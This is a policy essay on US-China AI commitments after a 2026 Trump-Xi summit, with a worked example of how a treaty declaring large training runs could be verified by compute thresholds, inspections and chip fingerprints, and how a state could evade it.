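Trump said on November 20 that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports. At the summit in Shenzhen the same week, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States is willing to discuss limits but has not decided to accept any.

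American AI policy has also changed quickly when a new president took office. In October 2023 Biden ordered companies to tell the government about very large training runs, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That May his Commerce Department rescinded Biden's rule on chip exports two days before it was due to take effect, as Dodge and Hochberg note. Neither of these domestic decisions broke a promise to China. But all the AI promises of 2024 and 2026 also rest on presidential authority, so the next president could drop them without asking Congress, and the Shenzhen understanding has no text to withdraw from.

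Congress could make one of these commitments last longer. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human judgment and accountability in the American military's use of AI, but neither has passed. Xi's promises also lack legislation that could bind him. His long hold on power may make them steadier for now, but they could change just as quickly if his interests changed.

Neither government has yet clearly broken an AI promise to the other, but few of the promises are specific enough to break, so these clean records mean almost nothing. The talks do show reluctance on both sides. China used its first meeting to attack chip controls, and the United States tightened those controls again on November 16, three days before the presidents met, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

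### An example: declaring large training runs

Suppose the two countries agreed to declare every training run above a set amount of computing and to let inspectors check the declarations. R Street objects that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because the size of a model is a poor guide to what it can do. The total computing used in training is probably the closest substitute. It equals

*C* = *N* × *p* × *u* × *t*

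where *N* is the number of chips, *p* the most operations one chip can perform per second, *u* the fraction of that speed achieved in practice and *t* the length of the run in seconds.

Biden's order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under license, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format usually used for training. At 40 percent of that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 2.9 million chip-days. The table shows how long that would take on clusters of three sizes. The last column assumes that monitors check once a month and that each check has a 20 percent chance of revealing an undeclared run.

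| Chips | Length of the run | Checks during the run | Chance of detection before it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 9 | 87% |
| 30,000 | 96 days | 3 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 1 | 20% |

The 20 percent figure is hypothetical, but with any fixed monthly chance of detection, monitors are more likely to notice a breach the longer it takes. At 20 percent a month, they would almost certainly have found the Krasnoyarsk radar during its roughly four years of construction, but a large AI developer could complete a breach before the second check.

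Punishment would also come too late to undo much, because the offending government could keep a copy of the trained model. The usual six months' notice of withdrawal would give little protection, because a country could lawfully prepare its chips and data, give notice and start training the day its obligations ended. If the rival is only eight months behind, a training run of one to three months could close much of the gap.

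Some methods of nuclear verification would still help. Satellites can find large data centers, much as they found missile silos, because the buildings need a lot of power and cooling. The parties could begin with a declared inventory of chips, as START I began with declared missiles, and set up a commission to settle disputes. McGuire estimates that China will make only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so an equal threshold would apply to far more American runs than Chinese ones, a problem familiar from warhead limits.

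In satellite images, a cluster training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips periodically store a digital fingerprint of the model they are working on. The developer would keep records of the training, and an inspector could later rerun small parts of it to check that they produce the same fingerprints. This might reveal a false declaration without giving the inspector the whole model. But it depends on finding nearly all the chips and making sure that nobody has tampered with them.

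A party determined to cheat could also get around the threshold. It could train in rented data centers in a third country, which inspectors could not reach unless the host agreed to admit them. It could stop just short of 10²⁶ operations, or use distillation to copy much of another model's ability with far less computing. Unlike a missile limit, the rule would weaken even if everyone obeyed it, because better training methods would let a run below the threshold produce a more capable model each year. The parties would therefore have to keep renegotiating the number.

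Inspections would expose secrets on both sides. American companies would fear that inspectors could learn their training methods or help steal a model worth billions of dollars. China would have to reveal how many advanced chips it has and where they came from, and an honest declaration could show American officials which suppliers to shut down next. Singapore has charged three men over an alleged scheme to disguise the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organizations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services, according to Dodge and Hochberg.

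To get such a declaration from Beijing, Washington would probably have to promise not to use it to enforce export controls. Beijing would then have to trust a promise it could not verify, and American critics say the United States would be in the same position with China.
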